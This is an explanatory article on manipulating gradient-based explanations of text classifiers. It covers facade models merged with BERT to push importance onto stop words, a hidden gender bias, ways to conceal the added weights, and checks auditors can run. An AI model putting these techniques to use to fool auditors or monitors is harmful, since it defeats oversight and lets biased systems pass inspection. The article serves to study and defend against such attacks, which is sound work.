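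A classifier accepts texts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible texts is finite. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ texts of 20 tokens, but the theorem holds for any finite number. So for every classifier, there is a smooth function that gives each possible text the same score as the classifier does and has any gradient we choose at each text.

The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that a neural network of practical size can compute it or that training would find it. A gradient that takes very different values at neighbouring points also has to change quickly between them. If two points are a distance r apart and their gradients differ by G, the gradient must somewhere between them change at a rate of at least G/r.

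### The invented classifier with altered gradients

The invented classifier's score ignores b, which is 1 for stop words and 0 for all other words. The classifier's developer could add a term that uses b:

$$s = \sum_i a_i - 1 + 10 \sum_i b_i^2\,(b_i - 1)$$

The new term is 0 when b is 0 or 1. Since b is always 0 or 1 for every word, every text keeps its score, confidence and label. Leave-one-out scores also stay the same, because removing a word produces another text, whose score is unchanged too.

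The slope of the term with respect to b is 10(3b² − 2b), which is 0 at b = 0 but 10 at b = 1. If "the" had a b of 1.01 instead of 1, the text's score would be 0.10 higher. No word has that embedding, but the gradient at "the" measures the effect of such small changes.

| Token | Gradient of s, original | Gradient of s, altered | Normalised importance, original | Normalised importance, altered | Leave-one-out score, both |
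|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (1, 10) | 3% | 44% | 0.01 |
| acting | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10% | 1% | 0.03 |
| is | (1, 0) | (1, 10) | 6% | 44% | 0.02 |
| truly | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 16% | 2% | 0.06 |
| great | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 65% | 9% | 0.37 |

Gradient-times-input for "the" is now 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 10.1, compared with 2.0 for "great". An analyst who looked only at these scores would conclude that the classifier's prediction depends almost entirely on "the" and "is".

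Input reduction now starts by deleting the words that carry the content:

| Word deleted | Text that remains | Score s | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | the acting is truly great | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| acting | the is truly great | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| truly | the is great | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| great | the is | −0.7 | 0.33 |

Deleting "great" changes the label, so the method restores it and stops at "the is great". With the original gradients, it ended at "great". The forward passes still guarantee that the reduced input is sufficient for the original prediction, and here they also kept "great", which the gradient had ranked below both stop words. But "the" and "is" are unnecessary. If the search had tried deleting each of the three remaining words, instead of only the lowest-scoring one, it would have removed both stop words and ended at "great".

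HotFlip does worse. With the six-word vocabulary that includes "dull", it makes these swaps:

| Swap | Estimated change in s | Actual change in s | Score after the swap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is → dull | −11.2 | −1.2 | 0.9 | positive |
| the → dull | −11.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 | negative |

HotFlip needs two swaps instead of one and ends with "dull acting dull truly great", leaving the decisive word unchanged. Its estimates are wrong by 10 because it extrapolates the slope at b = 1 to b = 0, while the added term actually falls to −1.48 at b = 2/3 and then rises back to 0.

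Replacing "great" with "dull" is still the best single swap, but its estimate of −3.0 ranks ninth among the 25 possible swaps. The eight swaps that replace a stop word with an ordinary word all rank above it. One of them replaces "is" with a second "great". Its estimate is −8.2, but it would actually raise the score by 1.8. Checking a shortlist with forward passes would therefore help only if the shortlist had at least nine entries. AllenNLP's version, which starts at the position with the largest gradient norm, would also replace the two stop words first, because the norm is now about ten times as large at their positions as elsewhere.

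Herbert-Voss and colleagues give a formula, due to the mathematician Le Gruyer, for the minimum rate at which the gradient must change. If a term is 0 at both b = 0 and b = 1, with slopes of 0 and 10, its slope must change by at least 24.1 per unit of b somewhere. The slope of the term above changes by up to 40 per unit between the two points, so a gentler function could meet the same conditions, but not a much gentler one.

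This alteration works only on texts the classifier labels "positive". For "the acting is slow", which it labels "negative", the added slope makes the stop words look like evidence against the label. Input reduction with signed scores then deletes them first, and HotFlip correctly replaces "slow" with "great". Absolute scores would still rank the stop words highest. Whitney's theorem allows a different gradient at every text, so a more complex term could reverse the slope for negative texts and mislead both methods on those as well.

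### The general result for data with few dimensions

Unlike texts, which are isolated points, images can change gradually, as when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that gradients can be manipulated for images too. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An image of 1,000 pixels is a point in 1,000-dimensional space, but most points in that space look like noise, and realistic images may vary in only a few dozen ways.

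If the data lie on a surface in the input space, a classifier's outputs on the data determine its gradient along that surface but not perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can therefore change while the predictions on the data stay the same. Similarly, if you know the temperature everywhere on a sheet of paper hanging in a room, you can work out how fast it changes along the paper but not how fast it changes as you move away from it. When the surface has far fewer dimensions than the input space, nearly all directions are perpendicular to it.

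Let d be the number of dimensions of the surface and D the number of dimensions of the whole space. Take any classifier g whose slopes are bounded, and any target map h, meaning a list of the D slopes that a manipulator would like an analyst to see. The theorem states that another classifier g̃ exists that gives exactly the same output as g everywhere on the surface, and whose gradient there satisfies

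$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde g}{\partial x_k} - h_k\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

Anders and colleagues first rescale g and h so that every slope is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each of the d slopes along the surface then differs from its target by at most 1, and the other D − d slopes match theirs exactly. With d = 50 and D = 1,000, the average squared error is at most 0.05. The two classifiers have the same training and test loss, so they can't be distinguished by measuring accuracy.

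The proof builds the new function out of small patches. Near any point of the surface, one can choose coordinates so that the first d run along the surface and the others measure the distance from it. If f is the original function on the surface and v_k is the slope wanted in direction k, then the new function on that patch is

$$F(x) = f(x_1, \dots, x_d) + \sum_{k=d+1}^{D} v_k\, x_k$$

On the surface, the coordinates in the sum are all 0, so F equals f. But the slope of F in direction k is v_k, which can vary from point to point on the surface.

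Finally, Anders and colleagues join the patches by taking a weighted average of them, with weights that change smoothly and always add up to 1. All the patches have the same value at any given point on the surface, so averaging doesn't change that value. The weights' own slopes cancel out because their total is constant, so the average keeps the slopes that the manipulator chose. The term added to the invented classifier works in a similar way, since it is zero wherever a word can be but has a steep slope there.

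Anders and colleagues also give a simpler example. A bank scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), shows the discrimination. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. If tax is always 40 percent of income, then 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that amount to the score without changing any decision. The gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000). For a woman with an income of 1 on the bank's scale, gender's share of the normalised importance falls from 90 percent to about 0.1 percent.

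The idea was tested on neural networks by training image classifiers to keep their outputs while producing maps shaped like the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the maps closely resembled the 42 on images the networks had not trained on. So for images, at least, ordinary training can produce manipulated models of the kind the theorem describes.

They tested no text classifiers and leave language processing to future work, so applying the theorem to text is an inference. One could try to justify it by assuming that token embeddings lie on a smooth surface, but the evidence is against that assumption. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted the tokens within increasing distances of a given token. On a smooth and fairly flat surface, the count should grow as a fixed power of the distance. In all four language models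 they tested, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the count departed from this pattern around some tokens by a wide statistical margin.

The possible texts are isolated points, and treating them that way makes the inference safer. A set of isolated points counts as a surface with zero dimensions, so d is 0 and the predictions don't constrain the slope in any direction. The theorem is then equivalent to Whitney's, and the arrangement of the embeddings doesn't matter.

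Removing an input also has a different effect in text than in the loan example. If an analyst sets the woman's income to zero but leaves her taxes unchanged, the inputs describe an applicant who cannot exist, and the manipulated score falls by 400.1. Deleting a token produces another possible text, on which the altered and original classifiers can agree exactly, so some checks that don't use gradients still work on text.

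### What ordinary training leaves open

If training doesn't determine some of the slopes, those slopes should be partly arbitrary even in a model that nobody has manipulated. Anders and colleagues think this is why saliency maps of images tend to be noisy. Melamed and Caruana (2023) studied the problem for text in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*.

Their sentiment classifier read film reviews of up to 500 words with 64 numbers per word, so each input had 32,000 dimensions. Nearly all the variation between reviews fell within about 6,000 of them. Padding in short reviews accounts for part of the unused space, so the unused share would be smaller for the words alone. Earlier theoretical work on simplified networks had found that gradients in unused directions, where the inputs hardly vary, are large and stay close to their random starting values during training. Melamed and Caruana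 proved that training a simple two-layer network twice from different starting points produces almost unrelated gradients in those directions.

They used this to filter out the arbitrary part of the gradients. They trained several copies of the classifier, discarded words with large gradient norms, and kept the words whose gradients agreed best across the copies. In a one-star review of a Steven Seagal film, the ten words with the largest norms were neutral, while the words they kept included "poor story" and "impossible plot". One review is weak evidence for the method, and the classifier doesn't necessarily use the words that seem relevant to a reader. But if large gradients can come from the random start of training, a developer who adds them on purpose is exploiting variation that ordinary training already allows.

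### Score gradients and loss gradients

Classifiers usually turn their label scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If z_y is the score for label y, then

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount t to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^t, so the probabilities stay the same. The amount can be any function of the input, as long as it is the same for all labels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of each score then changes by the gradient of the added function, which can be arbitrary. The probabilities and the loss stay the same for every input, so the loss gradient does not change either.

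This trick doesn't require any training. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took a standard image classifier and added the same number to every score. The number was ten times the total activity that one of the classifier's late layers computes for the top left corner of the image. Heatmaps based on the scores then highlighted that corner, whether the picture showed a football or a dog, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change.

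Rearranging Srinivas and Fleuret's formula for the loss gradient shows why it escapes:

$$\nabla L_y = \sum_j p_j \left(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y\right)$$

The loss gradient depends only on the differences between the labels' gradients, so adding the same function to every label's score doesn't change it. To make the loss gradient misleading, an added term must have different slopes for different labels. It must also add nearly the same value to each label's score on real texts, or the predictions would change. A term can do both because real texts are isolated points, and a function's values at isolated points don't determine its slopes.

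The invented classifier fits this scheme if "positive" has the score s and "negative" always has the score 0. Softmax then gives the same confidence as before. Here are the gradients at the word "the" for "the acting is truly great":

| Where the developer adds the term | Gradient of the "positive" score | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | (1, 0) | (−0.11, 0) |
| to both scores | (1, 10) | (−0.11, 0) |
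| to the "positive" score only | (1, 10) | (−0.11, −1.09) |

The altered classifier above corresponds to the last row. The developer in the middle row could add 10 × b to both scores, without needing a term that is zero at real words.

The distinction matters because methods use different gradients. Wang and colleagues' importance scores and the methods in AllenNLP Interpret use the loss gradient. Feng and colleagues use the gradient of the confidence, which is the loss gradient multiplied by minus the confidence. Adding a shared function to all the scores before softmax changes neither gradient. Anders and colleagues use the gradients of those scores, which they describe as the convention for such maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), likewise defines the quantity to explain in a problem with many labels as the score before softmax. An analyst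 who follows that convention can be misled by adding a shared function as well as by the harder manipulation.

Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a loss gradient can change a great deal even when the loss itself barely changes at any point, including points between real inputs. They add a small, fast wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope changes by up to 10. They also note that when a model is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so even a little noise can outweigh the real gradient.

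This raises the question of why the gradients of ordinary models are ever informative. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that a classifier's scores unintentionally also reflect how typical an input is of each label, and that score gradients look more sensible when this hidden model of the data is better. They trained one image classifier to improve the hidden model and another to worsen it. Compared with an ordinary classifier's gradients, the first classifier's were better at finding pixels that the network could do without, and the second's were worse. The first classifier was also about six percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. Their explanation is plausible for images, but they didn't test it on text, and they still advise against using score gradients to interpret a model.

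### Combining a classifier with a facade model

It is easy to write down a suitable term for a classifier with two numbers per word. For a network such as BERT, someone has to find one by training. The direct way is to train a single network to predict well and to have misleading gradients, as Anders and colleagues did with images. Wang and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments on text this noticeably reduced accuracy. They therefore divided the work between two networks and added up their outputs for each label y:

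$$\tilde f(y \mid x) = f_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x) + g(y \mid x)$$

The network f_orig is the original classifier, and g is the facade model, a smaller network. The facade model gives all labels nearly the same output, so adding it hardly affects which label is predicted. Its loss gradient is large at tokens the developer has chosen and small elsewhere. The merged model is the sum of the two networks, with the original classifier determining its predictions and the facade model dominating its gradients.

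The term added to the invented classifier is a simple facade model. On its own, it gives both labels a score of 0 for every text, and therefore a probability of 0.5 each, but the "positive" score has a slope of 10 at every stop word. A trained facade model only approximates this, because its outputs for the two labels differ slightly. That difference can change a text's label when the original classifier gives both labels nearly equal probabilities.

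The facade model's gradients also have to be large enough to outweigh the original model's, because the two are added together. If the factor in the invented classifier were 1 instead of 10, "great" would still rank first, with 39 percent of the importance, ahead of "is" with 24 percent and "the" with 22 percent. A developer can make the facade's gradients larger or the original model's smaller. Wang and colleagues tried both, training some of their original classifiers to have small gradients as well.

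One kind of facade model draws the importance to the first token of the text, and the other draws it to stop words. Neither needs to learn anything about the task, since a facade model only has to detect a position or a short list of common words.

A merged model is a different function from the original classifier, although the two may give the same label to every text in a test set. The gradient is accurate for the merged model, whose outputs would change quickly if the embedding of a stop word moved a little. But an analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that removing or replacing the stop word would change the prediction.

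### Who would alter a model's gradients

Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who develops the model and expects it to be inspected, for example by a regulator looking for bias. Most work on adversarial attacks instead assumes an outsider who tries to make someone else's model fail. The developer has full control over the model and wants to keep its predictions, because they make it useful or profitable. The auditor receives the finished model and uses gradients to find which words it relies on. With the classifier that tells surgeons from physicians, the developer would want the auditor to see large scores for "the" and "a" and small ones for "she".

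Other researchers mislead explanations by slightly changing the input instead of the model. Wang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for an audit because the developer can't change the text the auditor is examining. A facade model affects the explanation of any text the auditor chooses.

Someone other than the developer could also alter the gradients. Lerma and Lucas imagine someone who takes a model from a public repository, alters its score gradients and puts it back, to undermine people's confidence in it. Users would have trouble noticing, because the altered model gives exactly the same outputs.

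A developer may not need to alter gradients. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that when a company explains its own decisions, it has enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest, even without targeting a particular method. The company shapes the model and chooses the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the comparison data. Altered gradients are more of a threat when an auditor chooses the method and computes the scores independently.

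Cryptography can rule out some of these options. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a protocol that lets a company prove, without revealing its model, that it used the same model for everyone and computed each explanation correctly. The protocol can't detect a model trained to give harmless explanations for biased predictions, because that model's explanations are still computed correctly. To rule that out, the company would also have to prove how it trained the model.

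## What altered gradients did to both methods in experiments

For each of four tasks, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT classifier, merged it with a facade model, and ran the methods in Wallace and colleagues' toolkit on the merged model. The tasks were judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, inference on SNLI's sentence pairs, question answering on SQuAD, and telling surgeons from physicians by their biographies.

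The altered gradients shifted importance to either the first token or stop words. In tasks with two inputs, the first token meant the first token of the question or of the first sentence. The stop words came from the list in NLTK, a programming library for language processing.

### Training and hiding a facade model

A facade model needs misleading gradients and near-uniform predictions, and its training objective combines the two. Let A be the set of positions that should look important, a_j the normalised importance of the token at position j, and H the entropy of the facade model's predictions. Training minimises

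$$-1000 \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H\big(g(y \mid x)\big)$$

The sum grows as more of the importance falls on the chosen tokens, and the entropy grows as the label probabilities become more equal. Because a_j already contains a gradient, minimising this expression requires second derivatives, but only those that involve the embeddings of the chosen tokens. Training a facade model took less than two hours on graphics cards that were already old in 2020.

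As written, the objective rewards the share of the facade model's own importance that falls on the chosen tokens, but it doesn't directly reward large gradients. Whether the facade model dominates after merging therefore depends on how large the original classifier's gradients are. For sentiment and inference, Wang and colleagues also made a second version by first fine-tuning the original classifier to have small gradients.

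The facade model represented each token with 256 numbers. Combined with the original classifier, it was the size of BERT-large, the bigger of Google's two standard versions, and ran on the ordinary code for that model. Someone who opened the file could still notice two separate blocks of weights with zeros everywhere else. Shuffling the rows and columns hides the blocks, and adding a little noise hides the zeros. Neither step affected the output in preliminary experiments, but Wang and colleagues did not study concealment further.

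### How much the predictions changed

| Task | Original | Steered to first token | Steered to stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| Inference | 90.7 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| Biographies | 95.85 | 95.53 | 95.53 |
| Question answering, exact answers | 77.0 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Question answering, F1 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 83.3 |

Accuracy barely changed on the first three tasks. The drop on biographies amounts to one text out of the 313 in the validation set. The exception was question answering with stop-word steering, where the share of exact answers fell by 3.6 points. An auditor might not notice this loss without the original model to compare with, but a developer might not accept it.

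Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many texts, so Wang and colleagues also compared the labels directly. The merged and original models gave the same label to 99 percent of the sentiment texts and 98 percent of the inference pairs. On their own, the facade models had accuracy close to chance. The stop-word facade model correctly labeled 56.9 percent of the sentiment texts, which have two possible labels, and 34.3 percent of the inference pairs, which have three.

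### Whether the steering worked

Before testing input reduction and HotFlip, Wang and colleagues checked whether the gradients had changed. They scored every token by normalised gradient-times-input and recorded how often a chosen token ranked first. All figures are percentages, measured before and after merging.

| Task | First token ranked first | A stop word ranked first | Stop words' share of importance |
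|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 13.9 → 97.2 | 24.2 → 78.1 |
| Inference | 0.6 → 98.3 | 5.1 → 79.2 | 20.8 → 63.9 |
| Biographies | 5.8 → 97.4 | 2.9 → 87.9 | 15.7 → 62.0 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 12.1 → 40.8 | 22.5 → 29.6 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the text, gave little protection. A stop word still ranked first in 95.5 percent of the sentiment texts. For question answering, first-token steering worked against SmoothGrad in 62.7 percent of cases, more often than it did against the plain gradient.

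The steering was much weaker for question answering than for the other tasks, apparently because the original model's gradients were too large for the facade model's to outweigh. Poor training of the facade model can't be the reason, because on its own it ranked a stop word first 99.9 percent of the time. Fine-tuning the original model to have small gradients might have helped, but Wang and colleagues report no such version for question answering. This fine-tuning raised the stop words' share of importance from 78.1 to 92.4 percent for sentiment and from 63.9 to 83.7 percent for inference, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the original's.

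A repeat of the sentiment experiment used LSTMs for both the classifier and the facade model, to test whether the manipulation depended on BERT. With the facade model that targets stop words, a stop word ranked first in 0.9 percent of texts before merging and 71.2 percent after. With the one that targets the first token, that token ranked first in 2.1 percent of texts before merging and 81.2 percent after. The gradients of LSTMs, an older and quite different type of network, can therefore be manipulated too, though a little less completely than BERT's. The LSTM test measured only importance scores, so how input reduction and HotFlip would perform on these models is unknown.

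### Input reduction kept the stop words

For input reduction, Wang and colleagues used only the facade models for stop words. In question answering, they shortened the question and steered the gradients towards stop words in it. In inference, they did the same with the first sentence, whereas Feng and colleagues had shortened the second. Wang and colleagues ran the method with a beam size of one, which follows a single shortened text, and with a beam size of three. The figures are again percentages before and after merging.

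| Task | Beam size | Stop words in the reduced input | Reduced inputs with only stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1 | 21.7 → 61.5 | 4.8 → 28.3 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 16.5 → 56.9 | 12.8 → 49.5 |
| Inference | 1 | 16.0 → 63.1 | 2.7 → 33.9 |
| Inference | 3 | 10.0 → 54.7 | 5.2 → 43.3 |
| Question answering | 1 | 24.2 → 28.1 | 0.1 → 0.0 |
| Question answering | 3 | 16.9 → 20.5 | 0.4 → 0.8 |

Stop-word shares above 60 percent after input reduction suggest that the altered gradients kept stop words from being deleted until late, as the developer wanted. If the gradients had merely become uninformative, input reduction would have deleted words more or less at random, and stop words would have kept roughly their share of ordinary text. In one of the example reviews, "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis", that share is three words out of eight.

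A wider beam did not undo the effect of the altered gradients. It lowered the share of stop words by about five points for sentiment, but it did the same for the original classifier. It also made reduced inputs with only stop words much more common, probably because a wider beam finds shorter reduced inputs. An input reduced to one word has a stop-word share of either 0 or 100 percent. With a beam size of three, the sentiment texts that kept at least one non-stop word had an average stop-word share of only about 15 percent, so most texts were left with either only stop words or none.

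The merged model still gave the original label to all of these fragments, as input reduction guarantees. The invented classifier gives an idea of how a sentiment classifier can keep its label in half of all cases when only "the" and "of" are left. It labels "the acting is slow" negative, with a score of −1.6. Suppose input reduction uses absolute scores and always leaves at least one word. With the original gradients, it deletes "the", "is" and "acting" and returns "slow".

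The added term gives every stop word a slope of 10. The absolute value of gradient-times-input (for the score s) is then 10.1 for "the" and 10.2 for "is", compared with 0.3 for "acting" and 1.2 for "slow". Input reduction now deletes "acting", then "slow", then "the", and returns "is". The classifier still labels "is" negative, with a score of −0.8, because negative is its default label.

"Slow" and "is" are both sufficient, but the fact that "is" remained after reduction doesn't show that it mattered. Removing "is" from the full text makes the model slightly more confident (a leave-one-out score of −0.03), while removing "slow" makes it less confident (0.23).

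The 49.5 percent may have a similar cause. A classifier with two labels has to give one of them to a string of stop words. If it nearly always gives the same one, only texts with that label can shrink to stop words alone. The sentiment dataset has about as many positive as negative texts, so the ceiling would be around half. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues don't break the figure down by label, but it would be easy to test. It would also explain why reduction already ended at stop words alone in 12.8 percent of cases with the original classifier.

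The experiment's design probably affected the inference figures too. The second sentence stayed intact, and classifiers can often guess the label from it alone, as the shortcut with the word "politics" illustrates. When the first sentence hardly matters, almost any of its words can be the one left at the end, depending only on the ranking. In question answering, stop words alone almost never led the model to exactly the same answer, with or without steering. But the steering was weak there, so the small rise from 24.2 to 28.1 percent doesn't show how input reduction would perform with strongly altered gradients on such a task.

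Wang and colleagues compared the labels of the merged and original models on complete texts, but not on fragments. The facade model's slightly uneven outputs could decide the label of a fragment such as "of the", so some reduced inputs may be sufficient for the merged model but not for the original. Running the same fragments through both models would show whether this happens.

In the abstract on the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, Wang and colleagues write that input reduction "keeps more irrelevant input tokens". In the paper's own abstract, they make the stronger claim that all the tested methods identify unimportant tokens as highly important. The weaker claim is closer to what the experiment measured, which was how many stop words remained.

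### HotFlip wasted its first swaps

For HotFlip, Wang and colleagues followed the toolkit's version. They counted the swaps needed to change the label for each sentiment text in the validation set and for each of 1,000 randomly chosen inference pairs. They reasoned that the more swaps the search needs, the less the gradient reveals about the model.

When the altered gradients steered HotFlip to the first token, it needed about one extra swap. With the original sentiment classifier, 31.7 percent of the texts needed one swap, while 31.4 percent needed two with the merged model. HotFlip typically replaced the first token straight away, and because the toolkit never lets it replace the same token twice, the misleading gradient at that position had no further effect. From the second swap on, HotFlip chose among the remaining tokens, where the original classifier's gradients still influenced the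 choice. The same texts probably moved from one swap to two, though the two percentages alone don't prove it.

The manipulation also affected a measure it was not optimised for. Wang and colleagues had trained the facade model to shift gradient-times-input, but the model still misled HotFlip's search, which picks its position by the gradient norm.

Stop-word steering did more harm, because a text usually has several stop words and HotFlip tried those before the words that mattered. In the review about the midlife crisis, the attack on the original classifier replaced "solid" with "outright" and "examination" with "coli". On the merged model, it replaced "a", "examination", "of" and "the", but not "solid". An analyst who assumed the replaced words were the important ones would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relies on articles to judge films.

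Wang and colleagues plotted histograms of the number of swaps each text needed. The merged model generally needed more swaps than the original on both tasks. The histograms leave out texts that needed more than 16 swaps, so they may understate the difference. When the original classifier had been fine-tuned to have small gradients, the merged model needed an average of 6.6 swaps for sentiment and 5.5 for inference. Six swaps is a lot for a single sentence and leaves little of the original text to explain.

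Wang and colleagues call HotFlip "nearly useless" for analysing the merged model. For sentiment this seems fair, at least for the toolkit's version. The inference result is harder to interpret, because a footnote says that for this task they "only perturb stop words in the premise" (the first sentence). If HotFlip could replace only stop words in either model, it could not have picked an important content word even with unaltered gradients. The extra swaps would have to come from a poor order among the stop words or from poor replacements, which is still damage, but a different kind from what the sentiment test shows.

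The number of swaps is an indirect measure because it depends on both the position chosen and the new word chosen. The share of swaps that fell on stop words would have been more direct, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' original rules for swapping words would have prevented this symptom because they forbid replacing stop words. In the invented classifier with altered gradients, the best swap outside the stop words replaces "great" with "dull", with an estimate of −3.0, and that swap alone changes the label. The misleading slope exists only at the stop words, so excluding them restores the original ranking.

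The ban is a weak defence, though, because a developer who expects it can steer the gradients to other common words, or to the first token, which is often not a stop word. It would also keep an auditor from testing whether a classifier relies on "he" or "she", since NLTK's stop words include pronouns. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Current Fake-News Detection Systems*, Jensen and Scott mention "he" among the words they filtered out with NLTK.

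### Hiding a gender bias

The test on biographies was the closest to a real audit. Wang and colleagues tested whether a facade model could hide the gender bias they had encouraged in the classifier. They reused the stop-word model from the sentiment task rather than training a new one. Although that model was trained on film reviews, it still moved the importance to stop words in biographies. A developer could therefore train one facade model and merge it with classifiers for other tasks.

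In the original classifier, gender pronouns averaged 0.017 of the importance each, 15.2 percent more than the average token in the same texts. After merging, they averaged 0.006, 55.9 percent less than the average token. With SmoothGrad, their average fell from 0.017 to 0.007. An auditor who looked for pronouns with high scores would have found them below average and might have cleared the model.

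But the original figure was also weak evidence of bias, since a score 15 percent above average would hardly stand out in a text of about 68 tokens, the length that these numbers imply. The experiment shows that altered gradients can push a weak signal below the average, but not that an auditor using unaltered gradients would have caught the bias. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the prediction changes when "she" becomes "he", which would have measured how much the classifier relied on the pronoun.

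It is a little surprising that the pronouns' scores fell, because pronouns are on NLTK's list of stop words, which the facade model was supposed to make look important. But the training objective depends only on the total importance of all stop words, so the model can meet it by concentrating on a few frequent ones such as "the" and "of". That probably happened here. The pronouns lost about 65 percent of their importance, much like the words outside the list, which together lost about 55 percent. A different facade model might have spread the importance more evenly and drawn attention to "she". A developer could avoid that risk by leaving the pronouns out of the set A.

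### How far the results generalise

Each figure seems to come from a single facade model per setting, with no report of how much the results vary between training runs. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each facade model that put the most importance on the chosen tokens in the validation set, then measured the effect on that same set. In the notes to their code, UCI NLP's *Facade*, they recommend choosing the models to merge by hand, based on such measurements. This would be a flaw in a study of how often gradients mislead by accident, but it matters less in a demonstration of what a developer can do on purpose, because a developer would also pick the best version.

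The experiments show that the manipulation can be done with little effort for BERT classifiers with a few labels. They don't show how common it is, and Wang and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case stress test. They also did not test some ways of running the two methods, such as HotFlip with a shortlist checked by forward passes or HotFlip's original search over all positions at once.

By late 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the input reduction and HotFlip results or an extension to large language models. The theory doesn't rule out such an extension, since a language model's input texts are isolated points too. It is less clear whether it would work in practice, because a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and a small disturbance early in an answer can change everything after it. Among the four tasks, question answering had by far the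 most possible outputs, and there the stop-word steering had the least effect and reduced accuracy the most. This suggests that an extension would be difficult, though a single task is weak evidence.

Related work has mostly altered the input rather than the model. Sinha, Chen and colleagues, in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, changed the importance scores of texts by replacing a small portion of the words with similar ones. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, slightly altered the pictures given to CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. This moved the heatmap of regions relevant to the prediction, for instance from a bench to the ground, while the model still recognised the bench.

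On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the most highlighted regions before and after the change overlapped by 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical regions. No label's probability moved by more than 0.004. On another collection, Flickr30k, the overlap stayed between 0.73 and 0.87, so the heatmaps changed much less. These heatmaps compare parts of the image with the text and don't use gradients. The study supports the idea that an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, but it isn't evidence about whether a facade model would work on CLIP or on any current language model.

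## Checks that do not depend on the gradient at one point

Altered gradients mislead because the gradient at a real text describes moves in embedding space that are too small to reach any other text. An auditor can instead run the model on other texts, or measure how its output changes over longer distances in embedding space. The checks that need the least compute take a few dozen runs of the model, and those that need the most require further training.

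### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest check is to rerun input reduction with leave-one-out scores. With altered gradients, the invented classifier's reduced input was "the is great". The alteration didn't change the leave-one-out scores, so input reduction using those scores deletes "the", "is", "acting" and "truly" in that order, and again leaves "great".

The number of forward passes rises from 209 for a 20-word text to 20,099 for a 200-word review, so an auditor may prefer to first use the gradient to choose deletions until the process stops, then try deleting each remaining word with a forward pass. This can't bring back an important word already deleted in the first stage, such as "slow" when "the acting is slow" shrank to "is".

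Leave-one-out scores catch any alteration that changes gradients without changing the outputs on real texts. They miss redundant words, such as two words of praise when either alone is enough for the prediction.

### Comparing predicted and actual effects

HotFlip runs the model after each swap, so an auditor can compare the estimated change with the actual change without any extra runs. In the altered classifier, the estimated change for replacing "is" with "dull" was −11.2, and the actual change was −1.2.

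The same comparison works for deletions. Gradient-times-input, computed on the score s, predicts how far s will fall when the word is deleted. The table compares the altered classifier with the honest variant in which each word adds a²/2 to the score.

| Word | Altered: predicted drop | Altered: actual drop | Honest variant: predicted drop | Honest variant: actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
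| acting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| is | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| truly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| great | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 2.000 |

Sarpong and Commey describe a standard measure of this mismatch, called infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual change:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{predicted change} - \text{actual change})^2\big]$$

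Over the five deletions it is 40 for the altered classifier, 0.80 for the honest variant and 0 for the original.

The honest variant's 0.80 illustrates the difficulty with this check. Ordinary networks are curved, so their estimates are often far off too, and no fixed threshold separates an honest model from a manipulated one. The auditor needs a trusted model of the same kind for comparison, preferably one trained in-house on similar data. This is practical for BERT, since Wang and colleagues trained their slowest model, the original classifier for natural language inference, in only about five hours.

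Which words the errors fall on is probably more informative than how large the errors are. The honest variant's largest error is on the word that matters most, while the altered classifier's errors are on two words that hardly matter. A developer can't easily avoid the latter errors, because a high gradient-times-input score for a dispensable word predicts a large effect that deleting the word does not produce.

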